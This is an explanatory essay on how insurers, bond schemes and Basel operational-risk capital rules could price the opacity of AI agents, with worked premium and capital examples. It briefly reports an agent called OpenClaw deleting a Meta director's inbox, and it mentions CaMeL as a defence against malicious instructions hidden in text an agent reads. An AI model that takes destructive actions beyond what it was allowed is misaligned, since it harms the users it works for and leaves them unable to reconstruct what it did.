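# Charging for AI opacity: capital requirements, insurance premiums and liability bonds

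## What would it mean to charge for a model's opacity?

Charging for a model's opacity would mean requiring a larger or more expensive financial buffer for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is harder to check. Opacity is the degree to which outsiders cannot establish how a system behaves or will behave, whatever the reason. A financial buffer is money committed in advance to absorb losses, and people and firms whose activities can cause large losses often have to provide one. Banks hold capital, drivers buy liability insurance, and mining companies lodge bonds against the cost of restoring a site. Insurers and researchers are now working out what buffers AI systems should have, and opacity is one complication.

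Two hypothetical AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, handle refunds and account changes for online shops. Over the past year, each completed 10,000 tasks and made three mistakes, which cost about $2,000 apiece. Neither had a serious failure, such as leaking the customer database. One agent's developer lets outside testers attack it, read its logs and try it on a copy of a shop's own systems. The other's developer publishes an equally good record but gives outsiders no such access. Should the closed agent require a larger financial buffer?

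There is no evidence in the record that the closed agent is more dangerous, and its developer may have decent reasons for secrecy. The case for a larger buffer rests on how far anyone can rely on that record. This is separate from danger, since an agent that botches one task in fifty in front of every tester is dangerous but easy to check, while a closed agent may be perfectly safe. If buffers were sized only to demonstrated danger, the open and closed agents would need the same buffer until new evidence separated them, and the closed agent's developer controls whether most of that evidence ever exists.

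Closed agents are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found documented third-party testing for three and no information about such testing for 23. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. These figures cover only public information, so some of the 23 may have been tested privately, or their developers may have shown results to an insurer in confidence.

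### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A charge on developers needs a slightly different division. It would make little sense to bill the developer for a checker's technical illiteracy, since an insurer without AI engineers can hire some. And even experts who study a model thoroughly may not know how it behaves in one particular shop. So the three sources that matter here are that nobody can yet interpret the model's workings, that the developer withholds access or records, and that nobody has tested the system in the conditions where it operates.

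Uninterpretable workings are the hardest of these to fix. A large language model, the kind of AI behind most current agents, uses billions of parameters to calculate the likeliest next words, then picks one partly at random. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that the same input can therefore produce different outputs, and that the model's future behaviour remains hard to assess even when its developer publishes the parameters. Techniques exist for explaining individual outputs, but the explanations can misrepresent what the model did and can change drastically when the input changes slightly.

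A developer can fund interpretability research but cannot buy a finished method, because none exists. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) do not expect interpretability tools to be practical for investigating insurance claims in the near term. (The lead author works for an AI insurance start-up.) The developer can, however, pay to make the system less dependent on the model, the part nobody can interpret. Trout and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. CaMeL keeps the agent's commands architecturally separate from the data it processes, which gives a firm guarantee about certain attacks. An outsider can check this design without interpreting the model inside it.

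The two imaginary agents probably have this problem to the same degree. If so, a charge on uninterpretable workings would fall on both, and would act more like a tax on the technology than an incentive to be more transparent.

Withheld access is different because spending money can mostly fix it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing a system through its software interface and see limited non-public information. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, adds internal documents and staff interviews across the company, and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels aim to catch deliberate deception and could cost several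 million dollars a year, but Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible as of January 2026. Money could therefore buy a decent check for sloppiness, but not for deliberate deception.

Giving outsiders access to a model also has drawbacks beyond the audit fee. Auditors may see trade secrets or security details that would hurt the developer if they leaked. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that policyholders fear an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over cover. Many deployers, the firms that use a model, also have little access to give. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by UK financial regulators in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

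Records cost less than audits, but the developer or deployer has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was not straightforward to work out afterwards exactly what the agent had done and why.

The remaining source is untested use. Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objects in Rosanes (2026), *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, that benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Trout and colleagues add that two systems built on the same underlying model can fail in radically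 different ways, depending on the safeguards and instructions around it. Even thorough testing of the model therefore covers only part of how the shop's refund agent could fail.

More realistic testing reduces this kind of opacity, and either the developer or the deployer can pay for it. The deployer is often better placed to do so because it controls the setting. But the testing has to be paid for repeatedly, and it never removes the opacity completely. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the Gallagher Re report, including its point that the range of possible inputs is effectively infinite. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems.

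### Three ways to commit the money

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of its own loss-absorbing funds that a regulator makes a firm hold. Shareholders supply the money, by buying shares or leaving profits in the business, and the firm keeps it. The regulator sets the amount, usually by formula. When a loss occurs, the shareholders' stake shrinks before depositors and other creditors lose anything, and no payment changes hands. The requirement burdens the firm because shareholders normally expect a higher return than lenders do. These rules apply to banks and insurers, so a capital charge would affect AI mainly through the financial firms that use it, unless legislators extended the rules to developers.

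With insurance, a developer or deployer pays a premium, typically every year. The insurer sets the price, holds the money and pays out when a covered claim arises. If none does, it keeps the premium. An insurer with doubts about a customer can also narrow the cover or require particular safeguards without changing the price. Insurers back their policies with their own capital as well as premiums, and they must hold more of it when losses are volatile, as Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. The premium for an unpredictable system therefore partly reflects the insurer's cost of holding that capital.

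A liability bond is money or a guarantee that a firm provides in advance to pay for harm it may cause. A law or contract would set the amount, and the developer would deposit it with a regulator or trustee, or pay a bank or surety company a fee to guarantee it. Victims receive the money if the developer causes the kind of harm that the terms describe, and otherwise the developer gets it back. Bonds are attractive because a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award, and so have too little reason to take care. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), an economic model of AI providers and their insurers, includes a pledge of roughly this kind, which it assumes the provider cannot renegotiate after a verified failure. Catastrophe bonds differ in that outside investors put up the money and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens.

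### Known odds and unknown odds

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the example, small mistakes happen three times a year and cost $2,000 each, so the expected loss from them is $6,000 a year for both the open and the closed agent. Insurers add a loading to expected loss to cover capital, uncertainty, expenses and profit, and most of a charge for opacity would be part of that loading. Some of it may belong in expected loss itself. Chubb, a large insurer, lists hard-to-explain behaviour as one of the factors that raise the cost of defending a lawsuit, because it is difficult to show why a system reached its decision.

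Economists, usually following Frank Knight, distinguish risk from uncertainty. Risk means the odds are known but the outcome isn't, as in roulette, while uncertainty means the odds are unknown too. The serious failure in the example shows how much the difference can matter.

Suppose that leaking the customer database would cost $1 million, and that neither agent leaked it in a year of 10,000 tasks. If each task carries the same independent chance *p* of a leak, the probability of a year without leaks is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3 in 10,000. At that rate a shop should expect three leaks a year, so the clean record is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with an expected annual loss anywhere from zero to about $3 million. If outside testers then run 100,000 simulated tasks on the open agent and find no leak, the top of its range falls to about $300,000,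 provided the simulation resembles the real shop. The closed agent's range remains ten times as wide, even though it may be just as safe.

Pocock's claim, quoted by Rosanes, that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" seems too strong, because insurers do sometimes price unknown odds. Risk & Insurance reports Gallagher Re's own view that such uncertainty usually leads to higher premiums, narrower cover or both. Trout cites nuclear power as a success. With very little data, insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. But nuclear insurers also inspect the plants they cover, so the example supports pricing with little data much more than it supports pricing a model that insurers cannot inspect.

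Insurance theory already treats opacity as a problem in its own right. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from 1982 criteria for an insurable risk, which list information asymmetry, the gap between what the customer and the insurer know, separately from the size of the loss.

### What a charge would have to achieve

A charge for opacity must track something measurable, and the cheapest way to lower it must be to make the system easier to verify. Verification here means establishing a claim about the system through tests, inspection or records that do not depend on the developer's word.

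Nobody can measure opacity directly, so a scheme would need proxies, such as how much access auditors received, what logs the deployer keeps, or what share of real uses the tests covered. The AI Assurance Levels are a plausible scale for access. Refusals of access are also observable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. The interpretability of a model's workings is much harder to measure. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that there is no universally accepted way to score whether an explanation is correct or complete, and how much explanation is enough depends on who is asking.

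A surcharge for opacity can easily fail the test of incentives. Suppose an insurer adds $200,000 a year to the closed agent's premium, but even the most basic audit costs $300,000 and is needed every year. The developer saves money by paying the surcharge and staying closed, unless it can spread the cost of the audit over many customers. If the insurer waives the surcharge for any firm with a security certificate, the developer will buy a certificate. Staufer and colleagues found something close to this with HubSpot's Breeze agents, whose developer lists compliance certifications and an outside security test but publishes neither the test's method nor its results. Such documents may be useful, but they don't let an outsider establish how the agent behaves.

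A liability bond can reward opacity. *Insuring the Fallback* uses a 0.25 probability that the AI fails and a 0.60 probability that a failure can be verified, so the probability of a verified failure is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. If a bond pays only on verified failures, a developer that halves the chance of verification cuts that probability to 0.075 and halves its expected payout, without preventing any failures. Terms that count missing logs against the developer would discourage opacity, but they would sometimes penalise a firm that had done no harm.

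Letting testers examine an agent can also raise the total charge. If they find that it leaks data once in 5,000 tasks, its expected loss goes up, perhaps by far more than the opacity charge comes down, so a developer that suspects such a flaw has good reason to refuse access. Insurers can respond by charging every agent that is closed to testers the average price for that group. The safest developers then save money by opening up, which raises the average risk among the rest and therefore the price they pay. This stops working once an audit costs more than the next developer would save.

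## Why would a system that cannot be checked cost more to cover?

An insurance premium has to pay for the claims that the insurer expects, for its expenses, and for the capital it holds in case claims turn out worse than expected:

premium = expected loss + (cost of capital × additional capital held) + expenses

Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, use the same formula with expenses folded into expected loss. The capital term counts only the extra capital the insurer must hold for a new policy. Insurers hold enough capital to keep the chance of claims exceeding it below a limit, such as one year in 200, the standard in the European Union's Solvency II rules. The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. At 8%, a policy that needs another $100,000 of capital costs $8,000 more a year.

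Opacity can raise both the expected loss and the capital.

### Late discoveries and difficult lawsuits

A fault keeps costing money until someone notices it. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example, which handles about 190 tasks a week, starts overpaying by $40 on every tenth one. The shop loses roughly $770 a week. It might find the fault after a week if it has good logs, but without them it might take six months and lose $20,000. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* describes how AI errors can spread before an organisation detects them and can repeat across hundreds or thousands of transactions.

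Opacity may also raise expected losses by increasing legal bills. Liability insurers usually pay for the defence, and a decision that nobody can explain is harder to defend. Chubb expects the extra cost mainly in cases that depend on whether a product was faulty or someone was careless. Even experts who can test the system may be unable to say whether slightly different conditions would have changed its decision. This is plausible, but Chubb gives no figures.

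Opacity could also reduce what an insurer pays on legal claims, because injured customers usually have to prove their case and a missing log may hurt them more than it hurts the defendant. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This can reduce the insurer's payout while making the next attack more likely to succeed. Late discovery therefore seems a stronger reason than defence costs to charge more for opaque systems, at least until courts start to hold missing records against the firms that should have kept them.

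### Doubt that does not average out

Opacity can add a lot to the cost of cover through the capital term. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies, each of which pays $1 million if a shop's agent leaks the customer database. If the insurer knows that each shop has an independent 1% chance of a claim, it expects 10 claims, and about 19 in the worst year out of 200. Premiums pay for the first 10, so it needs about $9 million of capital for the other nine. If capital costs 8% a year, that comes to $720,000, or $720 per policy on top of the $10,000 expected loss on each.

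Now suppose that every shop's agent runs on the same closed model. The insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the model's true claim rate is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 4.2%. It still expects 10 claims, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42 = 10. But a one-in-200 year would now produce about 55 claims, so the insurer needs about $45 million of capital, and the loading rises to $3,600 per policy. The table also shows what the insurer would charge if it could find out which rate was true.

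| What the insurer knows | Expected claims | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Capital above expected claims | Loading per policy | Premium before expenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate is 1% | 10 | 19 | $9m | $720 | $10,720 |
| Shared rate is 0.2% or 4.2% | 10 | 55 | $45m | $3,600 | $13,600 |
| Shared rate is 0.2% | 2 | 6 | $4m | $320 | $2,320 |
| Shared rate is 4.2% | 42 | 59 | $17m | $1,360 | $43,360 |

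Selling more policies, which usually reduces an insurer's risk per policy, doesn't help much here. If *n* shops share an unknown claim rate *p*, and their claims are otherwise independent, the variance of the number of claims is *n* × E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *n*² × Var(*p*), where E means the average over the insurer's beliefs. The first term comes from chance and grows in proportion to *n*, so it shrinks relative to the total. The second comes from parameter uncertainty and grows with *n*². With 100,000 policies, the loading would fall to about $65 per policy if the rate were known to be 1%. With the shared unknown rate, it would still be about $2,660, and selling more policies could never bring it below $2,560.

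*Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) gives an example in which two experts put the chance of a loss at 0.1 and 0.3, and the insurer trusts them equally. For a single policy, this is the same as a known chance of 0.2. For two policies, the expected number of losses is 0.4 either way, but the experts' disagreement raises the variance from 0.32 to 0.34.

The insurer needs the extra capital only because the shops share a model. If each shop used a different model, and each model independently had the same 80% chance of being good, every policy would have a 1% chance of a claim and the insurer would need the same $9 million as in the first row. Opacity therefore adds a lot to the capital when half the customers use the model, but almost nothing when only three do. A charge for opacity would be badly inaccurate if it ignored how widely customers share the model.

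*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that businesses rely on a small number of model providers, so one bad update can affect every insurer whose customers deployed the model. Unlike a hurricane, such a failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. In the same paper, Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss, but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that private insurers should cover the ordinary harms that agents cause, and that a public or pooled fund should cover failures that hit many customers at once.

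The weak point of my 80/20 split, or of anyone's, is that it is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is no loss history for AI catastrophes, so insurers have to estimate how strongly customers' losses are correlated from cloud outages, faulty software components and bad model releases. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms deciding whether to adopt AI, assumes a figure instead, multiplying part of the premium by 2.56 to allow for extreme losses. That is reasonable for a simulation but little help to a real insurer deciding what to charge.

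### Disliking unknown odds

Insurers may also charge extra because they dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity. Most people would rather bet on a deck with 50 red and 50 black cards than make the same bet on a deck of unknown make-up. Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989) found this aversion among people pricing insurance, including professional actuaries. It was clearest for unlikely losses, and stronger when people priced as firms than as consumers.

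For the 1992 paper, Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 469 replied. The actuaries had to price a computer manufacturer's warranty on a component that cost $100 to repair. Some were told that experts agreed on the probability of failure. Others were given the same probability as a best estimate, but were warned that the experts disagreed and that the estimate deserved no confidence. The failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that if one component failed, they all would.

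When failures were independent, expected loss averaged 85% of the price actuaries quoted if the odds were known and 56% if they were ambiguous. When failures were correlated, the averages were 60% and 36%. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had been given the version with ambiguous odds and correlated failures.

The correlated version is more informative because it separates a dislike of ambiguity from the averaging problem. Either all the components fail or none does, so the insurer faces a single gamble, and a 1% chance is the same gamble whether the experts agree on it or it is the average of their guesses. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, therefore predicts the same price in both cases, but the actuaries charged much more when the experts disagreed.

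Underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk, behaved similarly. *Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports on 171 questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. One scenario was an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average response implied a premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability, $27,000 when they disagreed, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. For an earthquake with the same expected loss, disagreement about the probability raised the premium by only about 19%.

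These are hypothetical prices, and only 23% of the companies that received the underwriters' questionnaire took part. A later experiment, reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), found a smaller effect, which may not be aversion to ambiguity. In it, 80 US insurance professionals priced cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher when two advisers agreed that the chance of a claim was between 0.5% and 2% than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when one said 0.5% and the other 2%. But the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity could also have charged 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found aversion, but their correction used an expected loss of $1,125, when 1.25% of the $100,000 claim is $1,250.

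Training doesn't seem to remove people's aversion to ambiguity. Bosetti's *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* describes an experiment in which 84 professional actuaries were as averse as 125 social science students. Aversion was associated with trouble handling complex probabilities among the students but not among the actuaries, which suggests that the actuaries' aversion is more a preference than a mistake.

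Part of the surcharge may also make business sense. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention the winner's curse: when several insurers have to guess at a risk, the one with the lowest guess offers the best price and wins the customer, so each has reason to add a margin in case its guess is too low. But the margin can be a rule of thumb. One actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and labelled the number "Conf factor". Under a rule like this, a developer could halve the uncertainty about its system and see no change in its premium.

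Dietz and Walker offer a more systematic method for setting capital. Their insurer has several estimates of the probability that claims will exceed its capital. It gives the highest estimate a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α, and holds enough capital to keep the weighted average below its limit. If α is 1, the insurer uses only the highest estimate. When the estimates are spread symmetrically around a centre, greater ambiguity raises the required capital only if α is above 0.5.

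In their simplest case, the insurer is unsure only of the expected loss, considers every value in a range equally likely, and assumes that bad news about one policy is bad news about all of them. The extra charge for ambiguity then works out as

(2α − 1) × *y*/(1 + *y*) × half the range of estimates,

where *y* is the cost of capital. Suppose that *y* is 8% and that estimates of a policy's expected loss run from zero to $20,000. An insurer with an α of 1 adds about $740. If tests narrow the range to between $8,000 and $12,000, the charge falls to about $150, although the expected loss is still $10,000. This is about as direct a price for opacity as insurance theory provides. The difficulty is choosing α, and Dietz and Walker leave open whether it is rational for a company to follow such a rule at all.

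### What silence suggests

The insurer might also ask why the developer hasn't provided the missing information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose.

Suppose five developers have systems with expected losses of $2,000, $6,000, $10,000, $14,000 and $18,000 per policy. Each knows its own figure and can prove it for free, but cannot fake the proof. If the insurer charges silent developers their group's average, the price starts at $10,000. The two safest developers disclose to save money. The average among the other three is now $14,000, so the developer at $10,000 discloses as well. That raises the average to $16,000, and the developer at $14,000 discloses too. Only the riskiest developer is still silent, and the insurer charges it $18,000.

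The result depends on proof being cheap. If proof costs each developer $5,000 per policy, the two safest still disclose, but the developer at $10,000 stays silent because disclosing would save it only $4,000. It then pays $14,000, the average for the remaining three. The insurer overcharges it by $4,000 because it stayed silent to avoid the price of an audit, or perhaps for fear of leaking trade secrets.

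The argument also fails if nobody can verify the claims. Every developer would then say $2,000, and the insurer would learn nothing from it. The same problem arises with a model's uninterpretable workings. No developer can prove what happens inside its model, so the insurer learns nothing when a developer offers no proof.

For AI, the most serious failure is probably that developers may not know their own risk either. Suppose that half of the developers at each level of risk have never run the tests. They stay silent because they have nothing to show, and their average expected loss is $10,000. Developers with bad results can now hide among them. In the example, the price for developers that disclose nothing settles at about $11,700, and those that know their expected loss is $14,000 or $18,000 willingly pay it. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of 30 agent developers disclosed no internal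 safety results, which may mean that they had bad results or none. A developer that suspects a problem also does better by not testing. An insurer can remove the excuse of having no results by making tests a condition of cover.

Something similar happened with underground storage tanks in the United States. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an official estimate that at least a quarter of them were leaking. A test cost about $1,000, but many owners were reluctant to pay for it and for the clean-up that might follow, which could cost from $7,500 to more than $1 million. Few insurers would offer cover. State funds provided it instead, at an implied premium of roughly a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged, which probably did little to encourage testing.

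Some evidence suggests that insurers draw conclusions when information is withheld. Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers, which insure other insurers, because only 9% of them had answered a survey. When experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, reinsurers would probably write the policy and might charge more. When they suspected that "there is something you don't know that could make a difference", they tended to decline at any price. The interviews were preliminary, but they suggest that a developer that withholds access risks losing cover altogether, which is also part of Gallagher Re's concern about restricted models.

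### Does this punish safe systems?

A developer with a safe but complicated system could object that opacity is not danger, and that it is paying for harm it will never cause. In the 1,000-policy example, it would be right that the price is too high. If the model's true claim rate is 0.2%, cover should cost $2,320 per policy, but the shops that use it pay $13,600. If the true rate is 4.2%, cover should cost $43,360, and the shops still pay $13,600. Because the insurer can't verify which rate is true, it charges the same price in both cases, and shops using safe systems subsidise those using dangerous ones.

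But the insurer can't fix this by dropping the surcharge. It believes there is a one-in-five chance that the true rate is 4.2%. If so, with only $9 million of capital above expected claims, it would almost certainly fail, and some of its customers would have no cover when they needed it. Holding the capital costs money even if the model turns out to be safe.

Verification helps both sides. If the insurer could learn the true rate before setting its price, the average premium would be 0.8 × $2,320 + 0.2 × $43,360, or about $10,530. That is about $3,070 less than the price without verification, or $3.1 million a year across the 1,000 policies, so a $1 million audit that established the true rate would be well worth buying. The same audit would not be worth buying for a model with ten customers, and a safe developer of that size could fairly complain about being charged the higher premium.

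The objection also has force when the surcharge comes only from aversion to ambiguity, which reflects the insurer's tastes as much as its costs, or when the insurer charges more simply for complexity. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear power plant. A very complicated model that has passed 100,000 realistic tests may leave an insurer with less doubt than a simple, untested one, but a surcharge based on the number of parameters would still make the complicated model more expensive to insure.

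## Does operational risk capital respond to opacity?

An insurer can choose how much to charge for doubt about an AI system, but regulators set much of a bank's financial buffer by formula. Operational risk capital is the part of that buffer that would cover most failures of a bank's AI. The international rules for it come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards take effect when national authorities adopt them. An earlier version of the rules left room for doubts about an opaque system to raise a bank's capital, but the current version leaves almost no room for this.

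The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of losses from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, a bank's assets adjusted for how risky they are.) The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to the bank's reputation and losses from bad strategy. The Committee's list of loss types includes model errors, misoperated systems and disputes with suppliers. So if a bank's AI agent sends payments to the wrong accounts, the operational loss includes any fine and the money the bank can't recover, but not the business it loses if customers leave because of the scandal.

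Lending is a partial exception. When a faulty AI scoring system approves borrowers who then default, the bank will often record an ordinary credit loss. The operational data exclude losses already counted under credit risk, so there may be no record linking the loss to the AI.

### When large banks modelled their own losses

Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use an Advanced Measurement Approach with their supervisors' permission. Each bank built its own model from its past losses, losses at other banks, scenarios of rare disasters, and an assessment of its business environment and controls. The model estimated how likely different amounts of loss were over a year. The bank then held enough capital to cover the 99.9% annual loss, the amount that losses should exceed in only one year in 1,000. Suitable insurance could reduce the requirement by up to 20%.

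Doubts about an opaque system could affect the capital requirement through the scenarios or the assessment of controls. Suppose a bank puts a closed AI system in charge of payments, and the worst plausible failure would cost €400 million. Nobody has tested the system well enough to tell whether the chance of such a failure in a given year is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. The 99.9% limit requires capital against losses with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000. Taken alone, this failure would therefore require €400 million of capital if the chance is 1 in 500 and none if it is 1 in 2,000. If the bank considers the two equally plausible, the average chance is 1 in 800, and it should hold the full €400 million.

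If better tests ruled out the higher probability, the bank could release that capital. At an 8% cost of capital, this would save €32 million a year. In a full model, the bank's other losses would smooth out the jump between zero and €400 million, but the bank would still have a good reason to pay for tests.

However, the bank could save the same €32 million by writing "1 in 2,000" in the scenario without testing anything. Its supervisor would struggle to prove the number wrong, since no bank has thousands of years of records. There is some evidence that banks did skew their models in their own favour. In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to end the method, saying that it was too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too much to compare the results. The final rules of December 2017 removed internal models for operational risk.

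US regulators have since given similar reasons for ending the method. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to the Federal Reserve, summarises and endorses them. Banks have too few severe losses to learn from, the results depend heavily on judgement, and a bank may prefer whichever assumptions reduce its capital. The letter also lists the opacity of the capital models themselves. Any charge for opaque AI that relied on a bank's own estimate of its uncertainty would have the same weaknesses.

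### The formula that replaced the models

The current formula is:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures a bank's size, using its income from interest, fees and trading and some related expenses, averaged over three years. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The multiplier then adjusts for the bank's past losses:

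internal loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and the loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. When the loss component equals the business indicator component, the multiplier is ln(e), which is 1. Capital rises with losses, but more slowly.

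For a bank with a business indicator of €10 billion, the component is 0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. The table shows how past losses change the bank's capital requirement, and what the requirement is where the national authority fixes the multiplier at 1, as the rules permit.

| Average annual losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital if losses count | Capital if the multiplier is fixed at 1 |
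| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €0.80bn | €1.47bn |
| €98m | €1.47bn | 1.00 | €1.47bn | €1.47bn |
| €196m | €2.94bn | 1.24 | €1.82bn | €1.47bn |

Neither part of the formula depends on what technology the bank uses or how well anyone can check it. Suppose the bank in the middle row replaces 500 back-office staff with a closed AI agent. Staff costs and fees for IT services don't count towards the business indicator, so the indicator stays the same. The agent has no loss history, so the multiplier stays the same too. The bank would hold €1.47 billion before and after the change, and the same amount if outsiders could test the agent.

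If the agent then causes a €500 million loss, the bank's ten-year average rises from €98 million to €148 million, and its capital requirement rises by €200 million to about €1.67 billion. The increase lasts until the loss drops out of the data ten years later. This gives the bank some reason to worry about the agent in advance, but much less than the €500 million loss itself does.

An opaque system could even reduce the requirement. Suppose the agent prevents many routine mistakes, so average losses fall from €98 million to €70 million, but it also adds a small chance of a far larger failure than the staff could have caused. After ten years without such a failure, the bank's required capital would have fallen to about €1.34 billion, even though its worst possible loss had grown. This pattern seems fairly likely for AI, because people find and correct common mistakes through ordinary use long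 before they encounter the rare ones.

Some AI losses would never enter the calculation. According to the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter that sets out the formula, banks need not count events that cost them less than €20,000. They also leave out losses that an outside supplier pays for, and subtract insurance payouts they have received. A bank that insures its AI system well can therefore have a serious failure with little effect on its capital requirement, so any charge for opacity would have to come from the insurer.

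### Paying for bad records

The formula does charge for one kind of opacity, poor records of past losses. A bank with a business indicator above €1 billion normally needs ten years of good loss data, which an independent reviewer must check. If the data don't meet the standard, the bank must hold at least the full business indicator component, however small it believes its losses were.

For the bank with no past losses, this means holding €1.47 billion instead of €0.80 billion. At 8%, the extra capital costs about €54 million a year, which would pay for a lot of record-keeping. But the bank with annual losses of €196 million has the opposite incentive. With bad records its requirement might stay at €1.47 billion, while good ones would raise it to €1.82 billion. A bank that fails the data standard must disclose this publicly, and supervisors can remove the incentive to keep bad records by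 imposing a multiplier above 1. Without that power, the rule would reward high-loss banks for losing track of their failures, much as a bond that pays only on verified failures would reward developers for doing the same.

Supervisors could also use the records to learn about AI. Banks must record when they discovered an event and, if known, when it began. The gap between the two dates shows how long a fault went unnoticed, and late discovery was one of the better reasons for an insurer to charge more for an opaque system. Banks must also describe the causes of losses, in more detail for larger ones. The Committee suggests that banks could flag losses that may stem from climate risks. A similar flag for AI would gradually build the loss history that insurers lack. But neither the cause of a loss nor the delay in finding it currently changes the capital requirement.

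### Should past losses count at all?

Many authorities have decided not to count past losses in the capital formula. ORX, an association of financial firms that share data on operational losses, tracks these decisions. Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and India include loss history in their rules, although India has not set a start date. Australia and the European Union leave it out, as will the United Kingdom when its rules take effect on January 1, 2027. In those places, even a €500 million loss from an AI failure would change the formula's result only through any effect on the business indicator.

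The best argument for counting losses is that they reveal things about a bank that are hard to observe. Research by Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis, published by the Federal Reserve and cited by the Risk Accounting Standards Board, found that past operational losses help to predict future ones even after controlling for many financial characteristics. The number of past losses was generally a better predictor than their size. Curti and Migueis suggest that past losses may reflect the quality of a bank's controls, its culture and its appetite for risk.

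The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority disagrees with including past losses in the formula. According to ORX, the regulator considers rare, very large losses too varied to predict the next one well, and thinks losses from nearly ten years ago may be a poor guide to a bank whose business has changed. It also objects that the multiplier responds too slowly when losses are large.

These positions are compatible. Frequent small errors by a bank's AI systems are probably informative about its controls. But the loss record contains little about rare failures in a system the bank installed last year, and that record may become irrelevant when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Counting past losses would make the charge somewhat more sensitive to danger but would do little to make it respond to opacity.

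The Risk Accounting Standards Board gives the example of two payment platforms that earn similar income and process similar volumes. The business indicator, a measure of size, may treat them alike even though one runs on ageing systems, relies on manual checks and has unresolved critical audit findings, while the other has recent tests and fixes its problems on time.

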